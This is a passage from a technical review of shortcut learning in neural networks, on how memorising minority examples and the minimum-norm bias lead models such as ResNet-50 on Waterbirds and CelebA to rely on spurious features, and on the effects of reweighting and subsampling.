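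*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a shortcut's early lead can last, though it need not. The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network and does not use the NTK approximation. An input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. The other numbers are random.

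Updates strengthen the network's response to both the shortcut and XOR, but the part of the update that starts the XOR response is smaller by a factor of about √d. The network's answers soon depend almost entirely on the third number. The large margins on majority examples then slow further learning of the shortcut, and slow the learning of XOR even more. By the end of the period the proof covers, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would normally be enough to learn XOR.

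This requires an extreme correlation. λ must be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. The network also trains on new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise any. A network can therefore come to rely on a shortcut without memorising anything, but then it gets the exceptions wrong. In contrast, the ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds saw its 240 mismatched birds repeatedly and got them all right.

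With a larger, fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar found in simulations that the network could eventually learn XOR. Some neurons specialised in XOR and others in the shortcut, which the network did not forget. In a simplified model of a single neuron, the response to XOR grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

once the shortcut has levelled off. This is about 0.28 for 5% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%, so reducing the exceptions to a fifth makes the relevant feature grow about three times more slowly. The full network has no such proof yet.

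The training procedure also affects how long the shortcut's lead lasts. In a Colored MNIST experiment, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that the network learned colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, and training on smaller batches reduced it. The paper's theory also links small batches to learning the relevant feature, but assumes the network has already formed a separate part for each feature. The proof for XOR needs large batches, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

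### Cues that occur in only a few examples

The shortcuts described so far are present in most of the training data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how few examples a network needs to learn a shortcut. They describe an earlier case of a face classifier whose training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any image with a pink background.

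To test this systematically, they added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a layer of random noise, to a few training images from one class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. After training, they added the same pattern to the test images and measured the share for which this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, adding it to just one to three training images raised this share significantly on all three datasets and for both classes they tried.

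Availability mattered here too, since networks generally picked up noise spread across the whole image more easily than a small mark. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not reveal the problem. Once about 10 to 100 training images contained the pattern, accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further.

These patterns were artificial, so Yang and colleagues also used photographs labelled by object and setting. They removed every training image with a given setting, such as autumn, then put back a few that all showed the same object. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the result and checked whether it began to predict that object for other autumn pictures. Ten such photographs had a significant effect in five of nine trials. Models can therefore learn natural cues from this few examples, but less consistently than strong artificial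 ones.

Frequent features slow the learning of rare ones, an effect called gradient starvation, but a rare cue can have a strong effect even if the network learns it only weakly. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, each update adds a multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so a pattern in a single image becomes part of the weights along with the rest of that image. If no other image contains the pattern, nothing in the data counteracts it. In an analysis of linear regression, Yang and colleagues found that the pattern's effect jumps sharply as soon as its frequency rises above zero, provided the pattern is strong compared with the random variation around it.

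### From a shared shortcut to a detail of one example

A cue found in a single image is an example-specific feature. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) studied such cues by surrounding each training image with its own random noise, which was unrelated to the label. They trained a model on these images, then showed it only the noise. If the model still gave the right label more often than chance, it must have memorised which label went with that noise.

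Their theory splits this effect into two parts. The first is stability, which is how much the model's output changes when one training example is added. The second is feature alignment, which measures how similar the background alone is to the full training image in the model's internal features, after allowing for what the other training examples already cover. Let z_i be a training image with label g_i, and let s_i be the same image with its relevant part removed or replaced. If f is the model trained on all the data, f_{−i} is the model trained without example i, and γ is the alignment, then

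$$f(s_i) = f_{-i}(s_i) + \gamma\,\big(g_i - f_{-i}(z_i)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the error that a model trained without the image makes on it, which is also the correction needed to fit the image. Suppose the label is 1, the model trained without the image outputs 0.2 for it, and γ is 0.3. Fitting the image raises the output for the full image by 0.8 and the output for the background alone by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The background receives this share of the correction even though it never helped to predict any other label. The correction corresponds to Feldman's leave-one-out score, but it measures a change in output rather than in the probability of a correct answer.

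It follows that models memorise such backgrounds less when they generalise better, since they need smaller corrections. Bombari and Mondelli derive the bound

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(s_i), g_i\big) \le \gamma\,\sqrt{R}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(g_i)}$$

where R is the mean squared error on new data of the model trained without the example. The alignment depends on the type of model and on its activation function, the nonlinear step applied in each unit. The exact results cover models that have fixed features, train with squared error and fit every label, including the NTK approximation. They also assume that the background is independent of the relevant part of the image. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ordinary fully connected, convolutional and ResNet networks followed the predicted pattern.

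The noise around one image and the water behind a thousand birds differ mainly in how many training examples share the cue. Yang and colleagues covered most of this range in MNIST by adding the same patterns to between one and 5,000 of the roughly 6,000 images in a class. There was no point at which the pattern changed from a memorised detail into a shortcut. They call the rare case "partial memorization" because the network stores an association with part of an example, which then affects how it handles other inputs.

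The leave-one-out score depends on how many training images contain the cue, even if the network uses the cue in the same way. Suppose a network classifies an oddly drawn zero correctly only because of a yellow square in the corner. If no other training image has the square, leaving this one out removes the cue, so the network gets the zero wrong and its score is high. If twenty other zeros have the square, the network can learn the cue from them, and the score is low. In the first case, the network has memorised the zero by the usual definition, and it has done so through a shortcut that could make it classify a seven with a yellow square as a zero. An ordinary zero would have a low score even if it were the only image with the square, because the network could recognise it from the other zeros. The network might still learn the square from it, so an example with a low score may have taught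 the network a shortcut.

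## How memorised exceptions remove the pressure to learn the relevant feature

A shortcut's early lead need not last. The exceptions still have high losses, and learning the relevant feature would lower them. Bayat and colleagues argue that memorisation gives the network another way to lower these losses, and that the shortcut keeps its lead as a result. Their argument has four steps:

1. The network learns the shortcut first, because it is easier to extract, and this fits the majority examples.
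2. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the minority examples.
3. Each minority example has details of its own, which the network can use to fit these examples one by one.
4. The loss is then close to zero, so little is left to push the network towards the relevant feature.

Bayat and colleagues compare this to Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy. Ptolemy added epicycles (orbits within orbits) to account for planets that sometimes seem to move backwards. The additions made the model match the observations, which hid the error in its basic assumption.

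On this view, a shortcut in the training data makes a network generalise badly only when the network also memorises training examples.

### How fitting the exceptions changes the updates

With cross-entropy, an example with margin m contributes to an update in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). The total pull towards the relevant feature is the sum of these factors over all examples. The net pull towards the shortcut is the majority's sum minus the minority's.

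Suppose there are 900 majority examples with a margin of 5 and 100 minority examples with a margin of −1. A model would produce these margins if the relevant feature contributed 2 to every margin, and the shortcut added 3 for the majority and subtracted 3 for the minority. Now suppose the model memorises the minority examples, which raises their margins to 5 as well.

| | Before memorising | After memorising |
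|---|---|---|
| Sum over the majority | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Sum over the minority | 73.1 | 0.7 |
| Pull towards the relevant feature | 79.1 | 6.7 |
| Net pull towards the shortcut | −67.1 | 5.4 |

Before memorisation, the minority examples supply 92% of the pull towards the relevant feature, despite being only 10% of the data. Memorising them cuts the total pull towards that feature to about a twelfth of its earlier size. It also removes the pressure against the shortcut, so updates that had been weakening the model's response to the shortcut now strengthen it again.

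The memorised details of the training examples do not help with a new minority example. The relevant feature still contributes 2 to the margin and the shortcut contributes −3, so the average margin is −1 and the model usually gets the example wrong.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so some pressure to learn the relevant feature remains after the network memorises the exceptions. However, the network then learns that feature much more slowly.

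### Switching memorisation on and off

Bayat and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data in which they could control whether memorisation was possible. Each input has three parts:

$$x = (x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon)$$

The relevant feature x_y varies around the label y, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut x_a varies around a second attribute a, also +1 or −1, and γ sets the shortcut's scale. The last part, ε, consists of d random numbers with variance σ_ε², unrelated to both y and a. In a photograph of a cow or a camel, x_y would correspond to the animal, x_a to the grass or sand, and ε to pixel differences between photos that are unrelated to the animal or the background.

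The variables *a* and *y* matched in 90% of the training examples and 50% of the test examples. The scale γ was 5, which made the shortcut easier to learn.

Without the random numbers, the model first learned the shortcut and got the majority right. Only the relevant feature could then correct its errors on the minority, so the model shifted to that feature and generalised well to new examples from both groups. With the random numbers, training started the same way, but the model used them to fit the minority examples. Its training loss reached zero, but it failed on new minority examples. In a version with two shortcuts, it did no better than chance on new examples from the smallest group.

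The number of random dimensions, d, matters because the two ways of fitting the minority compete. In the example with 100 exceptions, a small update of size η raises every margin by about 79η through the relevant feature, and raises each exception's margin by about 0.73η × σ_ε²d through its own random numbers. Both figures leave out the weakening response to the shortcut, which also helps the exceptions. With a variance σ_ε² of 1, memorising is faster if d is more than about 108. More exceptions would favour the relevant feature, because they all strengthen it together, whereas each has to be memorised separately.

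The linear model that Puli and colleagues used to demonstrate the effect of large margins failed in the same way. Its training set had 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each, and 298 of the numbers in each example were random. The shortcut had a scale of 10 and was right 90% of the time. On new data, the model was about 90% accurate where the shortcut worked and about 30% accurate where it did not, and training for 50,000 passes did not fix this.

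This model had fewer weights than training examples and could not have fitted 1,000 random labels, but it only needed enough spare capacity to memorise about 100 exceptions. A network may therefore be vulnerable to the same problem even if it is too small to memorise its whole training set.

### The theorem and its conditions

Bayat and colleagues also state a theorem for a linear model that minimises the average cross-entropy loss plus a weight-decay penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². In the table, n is the number of training examples, m the number in the majority, and ρ the share of training examples in which the shortcut matches the label. The symbol ≫ means "much larger than" as the training set grows. The last three conditions apply only to the case with example-specific noise.

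| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| n → ∞ | Random variation between training sets averages out |
| λ → 0 | Weight decay becomes too weak to prevent a perfect fit |
| λ√n → ∞ | Weight decay fades slowly enough that the weights on the noise hardly affect answers on new examples |
| ρ > 0.501 | The shortcut predicts the training labels better than chance |
| σ_ε stays above zero | Each example has details the model can memorise |
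| d ≫ log n | The noise in any two examples is nearly perpendicular |
| γ ≫ σ_ε√(d/m) | The shortcut is strong compared with the noise |

Under the theorem, the model fits every training example in both cases. Without noise, its answers on new examples match the label y with a probability approaching 1, whereas with noise they match the shortcut attribute a instead. In the noisy case, accuracy on a test set where y and a are uncorrelated would be 50%, with every majority example right and every minority example wrong.

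The proof looks at the point where the gradient of the loss exactly balances the weight decay. Let P be the sum of the factors 1/(1 + e^m) over the majority (here m is the margin again), and let Q be the sum over the minority. If the relevant feature equals y and the shortcut equals γa, the model's responses to the two features at that point are

$$r_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{P+Q}{n\lambda}, \qquad r_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{\gamma^2 (P-Q)}{n\lambda}$$

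The response to the shortcut is the larger of the two if

$$\frac{Q}{P} < \frac{\gamma^2-1}{\gamma^2+1}$$

For γ = 5, the threshold is about 0.92. In the case with 900 majority and 100 minority examples, Q/P was about 12 before memorisation and 0.11 afterwards. A final model that relies on the shortcut must therefore have a small total residual error on the minority, which it can achieve only by using example-specific details.

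Bayat and colleagues describe the condition on γ as ensuring that gradient descent learns the shortcut faster, but their proof concerns only the final solution. For a linear model with weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so a model that initially relied on the relevant feature would reach the same solution. The theorem therefore supports a claim about which solution training favours. The claim that the model learns the shortcut first and is then no longer under pressure to change rests on the simulations.

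The conditions for the noisy case also seem too weak. The last step of the proof relies on Puli and colleagues' theorem about max-margin classifiers, which requires the number of exceptions, k, to be less than n/10 and d to be at least a constant times k log(3n). Bayat and colleagues' condition on d does not involve k.

The number of exceptions, k, matters because memorised exceptions interfere with one another. Puli and colleagues' proof uses a simple way to memorise them, in which the weights on the noise are the sum of each exception's noise multiplied by its label. If the variance is 1, an exception's own noise adds about d, the number of noise dimensions, to its margin, while the other exceptions add or subtract a random amount of around √(dk). With 298 noise dimensions and 100 exceptions, these amounts are about 298 and 173. More careful weights can reduce the interference.

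But d could grow as slowly as (log n)² and still satisfy d ≫ log n. With a million examples, of which 100,000 are exceptions, d would be about 190 and the interference about 4,400. No other choice of weights would help, because a linear classifier can fit random labels for only about two random points per dimension. To fit all the training examples, the model would have to rely more on the relevant feature than on the shortcut, which contradicts the theorem. The noisy case therefore needs something like the stricter condition that the number of noise dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of exceptions.

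### Self-influence on Waterbirds

The evidence from real images comes from Bayat and colleagues, who estimated higher self-influence for the minority groups in Waterbirds under standard training. They repeated the analysis for two methods that improve worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, somewhat lowered the scores for waterbirds on land. Memorisation-aware training, their own method, lowered scores overall and made them more similar across groups.

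These results fit the argument, but they also fit a simpler account, that the network relies on the background for some other reason. As with the cow on sand, an exception can score high whenever the network has learned from the other images to rely on the background. The scores therefore show that the network fits many exceptions individually, but not that doing so stopped it from learning to recognise birds. In the comparison between methods, lower self-influence could be a result of better generalisation as well as a cause, because a network that learns to recognise birds has less need to memorise the exceptions.

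Fazla and Hashemi give another reason not to treat a high score as a property of the bird. They examined EL2N, which measures an example's difficulty by the gap between the network's predicted probabilities and the label. Removing the backgrounds from Waterbirds images changed the scores considerably, so an ordinary bird could score higher than an unusual one just because of its background. EL2N differs from self-influence, but both depend on what the network has learned from the other images.

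### Adding noise to Colored MNIST

A more direct test is to give images extra details that a network could memorise. Li, Gai and Zhang did this in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, though they were testing a different theory. The task was again to tell low digits from high ones, and colour matched the label for 90% of the training images. They measured shortcut bias by counting how often the network chose the label indicated by colour when the digit indicated a different one.

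Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 increased the shortcut bias, even though the noise contained no information about the label. This is expected if memorising exceptions removes the pressure to learn the relevant feature, since the noise gives each image its own pattern that the network can use to recognise it.

Li, Gai and Zhang explain the result differently. In their theory, which gives colour and digits separate parts of the network, the colour part cannot separate two red images with different labels, so it must also fit noise to reduce the loss. Noise slows the learning of both features over time, by a factor of e^(−τt), where t is time and a higher τ represents more noise. Colour starts out stronger, and if learning slows quickly, the digit part does not have time to catch up. In a simulation with starting strengths of 0.4 for colour and 0.02 for digits, the digit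 part became stronger than the colour part when τ was 0.3, but not when it was 0.8.

In both explanations, the network reduces its loss by fitting noise. But for Bayat and colleagues, the crucial change is that the exceptions stop contributing to the updates, whereas in Li, Gai and Zhang's equations, learning fades for both features whether or not the network has fitted the exceptions.

A third possibility is that noise makes digits harder to recognise than colours, which would involve no memorisation. The researchers found that colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation in their original data and digit category for 16.6%. They also proved, for a simplified model of the similarities between images, that noise can completely hide a weak feature while leaving a stronger one detectable.

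Drawing new noise every time the network sees an image would help distinguish these explanations. The digits would be just as hard to see, but no image would have a fixed noise pattern to memorise. If memorising exceptions removes the pressure to learn the digits, the shortcut bias should fall.

Another of their experiments suggests that the opportunity to memorise does not alone determine which feature a network learns. They trained two networks on Colored MNIST with weaker noise, one using the full dataset for every update and the other using batches of 128. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy with a loss near zero. The researchers then compared images by their gradients, which indicate how each image would change the network's weights. The gradients separated the images mainly by colour with full-dataset updates and mainly by digit with small batches. For the linear model in the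 theorem, batch size could not affect the final solution if training reached the minimum.

### Does the network have to memorise first?

The argument assumes that training on the exceptions would eventually teach the network the relevant feature if it did not memorise them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds that complicate this argument.

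| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

This network still misclassified 113 of its 240 minority training images. Each of those images had a negative margin, so its factor in the updates was at least 0.5. The pressure to learn the relevant feature therefore remained strong, yet the network did worse on new landbirds on water than the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues did on its worst group. The ResNet-50 had fitted its training set perfectly and was 60.0% accurate on that group. The two networks had different training settings, and longer training might have improved this one, but its poor results cannot be due to the exceptions having lost their influence on training. In the proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the network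 relies on the shortcut without memorising anything.

You et al. found signs of memorisation in the exceptions that the network classified correctly. Zeroing one to three of its channels changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points in the minority groups, but by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, so these channels seem to have stored information specific to the training images.

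In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) tested whether such memorisation harms generalisation. They trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA, where blond men are the smallest group. For each of 100 blond men and 100 other people, they removed units from the network until its prediction for that person changed, choosing units whose removal had little effect on other images. They needed to remove fewer units for the blond men. In about 75% of cases, removing the units tied to one blond man improved test accuracy on the worst-performing group.

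In one experiment, every image could use the same 20% of the units in one layer during training, plus a random selection of the remaining units. The remaining units were meant to store memorised details. With all the units active during testing, accuracy on the worst group was about 45%, similar to standard training. Switching off the remaining units raised it to about 80%.

This result supports the view that memorisation is harmful, but is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the lost-pressure argument. The network had units for memorising the exceptions, and its shared units still learned enough about hair colour to classify most of the worst group correctly. Memorisation may do some of its harm by interfering with the network's answers on new images, rather than by preventing it from learning the relevant feature. The altered training may also have caused the shared units to learn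 more about hair than they otherwise would, so the result does not rule out lost pressure in a standard network.

### When the relevant feature is imperfect

In the artificial data without noise, the model could reach zero loss by using the relevant feature alone. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes this as one of the standard cases in research on shortcuts, where the relevant feature predicts every training label but is harder to learn, and the shortcut predicts only some of them. The common assumption that the relevant feature is enough is reasonable for Waterbirds, but less so for the photographs of skin lesions, where the doctors' ink marks may have added information.

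If the relevant feature predicts the label imperfectly, a model can rely more on the shortcut even when memorisation is impossible. Suppose the relevant feature matches the label 75% of the time and the shortcut 90%, with independent errors. The best predictor on the training distribution weights each feature by its log-odds, log 3 ≈ 1.1 for the relevant feature and log 9 ≈ 2.2 for the shortcut, so it follows the shortcut when the two disagree. Relying on the shortcut improves predictions until the data distribution changes.

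The artificial data also keep the relevant feature, the shortcut and the example-specific details in separate parts of the input, whereas in a photograph they can overlap. The details that identify a particular waterbird on land might include an unusual branch, which would not help with any other image, or the shape of its bill, which could help with other waterbirds. If the network uses the bill to fit that image, it also learns something about the relevant feature. This cannot happen in the artificial data, because the noise in one example has no systematic connection to the label of any other. Memorising an exception may therefore do less harm in real images than in the theorem, depending on which details the network uses.

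## Why a network may settle on the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise

If the relevant feature is noisy, a network has to memorise some examples to fit its whole training set. A network that uses the shortcut has to memorise the minority examples, and one that uses the relevant feature has to memorise every example in which noise hides that feature. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue that training an overparameterised model tends towards the solution that leaves fewer examples to memorise. If the minority is small and the shortcut is clear, that solution uses the shortcut.

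### Weighting the minority helps small models only

The idea came from experiments on model size. Under ERM, Sagawa and colleagues' models did badly on the worst group at every size, with errors above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. They therefore trained with a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, p_g:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p_{g_i}}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

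This gives every group the same total weight, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

On CelebA, they trained ResNet-10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 through up to 10,000 random ReLU units and trained only a linear classifier on the result. The table compares the best small model on each dataset with the models large enough to reach zero training error.

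| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Widest networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random units | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough units to fit the training set | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a researcher looking only at the average would have chosen the largest model. The large models did about as badly on the worst group with weighting as without it.

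### A large majority and a clear shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues then reproduced the effect in artificial data. Each of 3,000 training examples had 100 numbers centred on the label y (+1 or −1) and 100 centred on the shortcut attribute a (also +1 or −1). y and a matched in 90% of examples. The numbers centred on y had a variance of 100, and those centred on a had a variance of 1.

The average of the relevant feature's 100 numbers has a variance of 1, so its sign matches the label about 84% of the time. The average of the shortcut's 100 numbers has a variance of 0.01, so it almost always reveals the value of a. A rule based on the relevant feature would therefore misclassify about 480 training examples, while one based on the shortcut would misclassify only the 300 minority examples.

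The results again depended on model size. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit the training set, and the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise centred on zero, a large model did best.

The size of the majority and the clarity of the shortcut both affected whether large models did worse than small ones. With equal numbers of majority and minority examples, large models had lower worst-group error than all the smaller models. When the researchers varied the noise in the shortcut and left the relevant feature unchanged, large models did worse than small ones only if the shortcut was informative enough compared with the relevant feature.

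Suppose there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples, and the relevant feature gives the wrong label for 10% of each group. Using the shortcut leaves the 50 minority examples to memorise, while using the relevant feature leaves 100. Discarding 900 majority examples at random leaves 50 in each group. The shortcut then still leaves 50 examples to memorise, but the relevant feature leaves only about 10.

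### Why memorising takes larger weights

Training does not count memorised examples, so the argument needs a reason why fewer of them should be favoured. Sagawa and colleagues derive one from the minimum-norm bias of linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can get every training example right, the data are linearly separable, and many different weight vectors w fit them. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of

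$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

The solution with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 is also the max-margin classifier. The smaller the weights required to reach that margin, the larger the margins are when the weights are scaled to a fixed size.

To separate memorisation from the use of features, the researchers combined the two features with random numbers in each input, a setup that Bayat and colleagues later adapted. Here, each example has N random numbers, each with variance σ²/N, which form its noise vector.

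The squared length of a noise vector is close to σ². The dot product of two different noise vectors is a sum of N random terms that mostly cancel, and its typical size is σ²/√N. With N = 10,000, this is 1% of the squared length, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular. Adding α_i times example i's noise vector to the weights therefore changes the output for that example by about α_i σ² but barely changes the output for any other example.

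Sagawa and colleagues say that a model γ-memorises example i if

$$|\alpha_i| \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}$$

which means that the example's own noise contributes at least about γ² to its output. Their proof sets γ² to 0.9, or 90% of the required margin of 1. This differs from the leave-one-out definition of memorisation. If the relevant feature alone gives an example a margin of 0.05, the model has to add 0.95 through noise, so the example counts as γ-memorised. Yet a model trained without it might still classify it correctly.

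Because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, their contributions to the squared norm add up. Let m_i be the margin that the relevant feature and the shortcut together give example i. The smallest squared norm that fits all the data for given weights on the two features is then about

$$\|w\|^2 \approx w_{\text{relevant}}^2 + w_{\text{shortcut}}^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\ 1 - m_i)^2$$

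Every example that falls short of the required margin adds to the sum, so the norm grows with the number of examples to memorise. The table applies the formula to the case of 950 majority and 50 minority examples. Both features take the values +1 and −1, and σ² is 1. Each row uses the feature weights that give the smallest norm.

| Training set | Features used | Smallest squared norm |
|---|---|---|
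| 950 majority, 50 minority | Shortcut only | 191 |
| 950 majority, 50 minority | Relevant feature only | 361 |
| 950 majority, 50 minority | Both | 143 |
| 50 majority, 50 minority | Shortcut only | 100 |
| 50 majority, 50 minority | Relevant feature only | 37 |
| 50 majority, 50 minority | Both | 37 |

The best solution for the full dataset puts a weight of about 0.67 on the shortcut and 0.32 on the relevant feature. It follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, so it gets essentially every new minority example wrong. For the balanced dataset, the best solution puts no weight on the shortcut, and its error is 10% in both groups.

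### The two bounds and the theorem

Sagawa and colleagues compare two kinds of solution that fit all the data, those that ignore the relevant feature and those that ignore the shortcut. For constants C₁, C₂ and C₃, they prove that some solution of the first kind satisfies the first bound below, and that every solution of the second kind satisfies the second:

$$\|w_{\text{use shortcut}}\|^2 \le C_1 + \frac{C_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{use relevant}}\|^2 \ge \frac{C_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

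Here n_min is the number of minority examples and n the total number.

They prove the first bound (their Proposition 1) by constructing a solution that puts a weight of 1.3125 on the shortcut. The shortcut's values all lie within 0.2 of +1 or −1, so this weight gives every majority example a margin of at least 1.05. It lowers a minority example's margin by at most 1.575, and adding 2.61 through that example's noise brings the margin back above 1. The solution's squared norm is then about 1.7 + 6.8 n_min/σ².

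The second bound (Proposition 2) holds because noise in the relevant feature affects both groups. If that noise has variance 1, the feature has the wrong sign in about 16% of all examples. A larger positive weight on the feature only makes those examples harder to fit, so the model has to correct each of them through noise. The squared norm must therefore grow with the size of the whole dataset.

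Theorem 1 extends the comparison to solutions that use both features. The minimum-norm solution cannot have a larger norm than the one constructed for the first bound, so under the theorem's conditions it can γ-memorise at most 0.5% of the majority examples. A model that made little use of the shortcut would need to memorise many more, because the relevant feature is so noisy. The minimum-norm solution must therefore rely on the shortcut, and its worst-group error is at least two thirds.

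The theorem's conditions are extreme. At most one training example in 2,001 may belong to the minority, compared with about one in 20 in Waterbirds. The minority must contain at least 100 examples, so the smallest dataset covered has 200,100. For that dataset, the shortcut's standard deviation can be at most 0.06, while the relevant feature's must be at least 1. The proof uses noise vectors whose products are at most σ²/n⁶. Since a typical product is σ²/√N, this would take around n¹² noise features, or more than 10⁶³. The conditions are this strict because the proof leaves wide margins. The worked example shows the same preference with 5% minority examples, but the theorem does not establish it for datasets like Waterbirds.

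For contrast, the theorem also covers a model with no noise features. With one minority example in 2,001, a relevant feature of variance 1, a noiseless shortcut and unlimited data, reweighted training gives a worst-group error below one quarter. This model cannot memorise the minority examples, so it must use the relevant feature to reduce their heavily weighted losses.

### Why the weights stop mattering

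Minimising the reweighted loss leads to the same max-margin classifier as ordinary training once the data are separable. When margins are large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying an example's loss by c then gives

$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln c)}$$

so a weight of c has the same effect as subtracting ln c from the example's margin. In the dataset with 950 majority and 50 minority examples, balancing the groups requires weighting minority examples 19 times as heavily, which is equivalent to subtracting about 2.9. On separable data, training keeps increasing all the margins without limit, so a fixed difference of 2.9 eventually makes no difference to the direction of the weights.

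*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that when a linear model is trained with an exponential loss on separable data, the direction of its weights approaches the max-margin direction at a rate of 1/log t, where t is the number of updates. The example weights affect the speed of convergence but not the final direction. If the data are not separable, the example weights do affect the final solution. For neural networks, the corresponding results concern the smallest margin after adjusting for the size of the network's weights, and they cover only certain architectures, such as ReLU networks without bias terms.

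Bayat and colleagues trained logistic regression on 100 points in a plane and cut the weight of half of one class in the loss to a tenth. This changed early training, but the classifier still approached the max-margin solution. Shifting the outputs for those points by an amount that grew with the model's weights did change the final classifier.

The equivalence holds only in the limit, which may be far beyond any practical training run. In the linear theory, the smallest margin grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of updates, so it would be around 14 after a million updates, and a difference of 2.9 would still be considerable. Sagawa and colleagues trained their Waterbirds classifiers to convergence with almost no weight decay, so these come closer to the theory than their CelebA networks. The CelebA networks trained for 50 passes through the data, and the limiting result alone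 cannot explain why weighting had already lost its effect by then.

The equivalence also depends on the loss. If the loss falls off as a power of the margin, m^(−a), weighting an example by c is equivalent to dividing its margin by c^(1/a), and this effect does not fade as margins grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that overparameterised models trained with such losses respond better to example weights.

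Preventing a perfect fit can also restore the effect. When Sagawa and colleagues increased weight decay on CelebA from 0.0001 to 0.1, the large reweighted networks no longer reached zero training error, and their worst-group error fell considerably. Stronger weight decay also raised average error, and on CelebA a small network still had the lowest worst-group error. In some settings, avoiding the shortcut may require an imperfect fit. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved for a simple model that any learning rule that fits all the training data, even with an arbitrarily small margin, cannot be invariant to the shortcut. A rule that does not fit all the data can be.

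### Discarding most of the majority

This argument is a reason to remove majority examples instead of giving the minority more weight, because removing them lowers the number of examples that a model using the relevant feature would have to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues randomly reduced every group to the size of the smallest one, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds, and then trained with the ordinary loss.

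| CelebA model | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, full data, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, 3.4% of the data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

With balanced subsets, larger models did better on both measures, but training on a subset raised the average error. The best network trained on all of CelebA with the ordinary loss had an average error of 4.6%, less than half that of the network trained on the subset.

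*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) points out that subsampling can change the final classifier even without weight decay, because it may remove the examples closest to the decision boundary. These examples determine a max-margin classifier, and reweighting keeps them in the training set.

This suggests another reason why subsampling works. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, studied groups that have the same spread but different centres. The most extreme examples in a larger group tend to lie further from its centre, which can tilt the max-margin boundary. For a normal distribution, the most extreme of n values is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations from the mean. In Waterbirds, that is 4.0 standard deviations for the 3,498 landbirds on land and 2.8 for the 56 waterbirds on land. Balancing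 the groups makes their extremes similar. If the values have a fixed maximum, as in a uniform distribution, both groups already come close to it and balancing doesn't help.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also reduced the last layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 to four numbers per Waterbirds image. Training a linear classifier on these numbers with balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89%. Such a classifier can memorise very little, so a reduced need to memorise is unlikely to explain the whole gain. However, the network that produced the numbers had already trained on the full dataset and may have memorised some of it.

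### When the relevant feature is perfect

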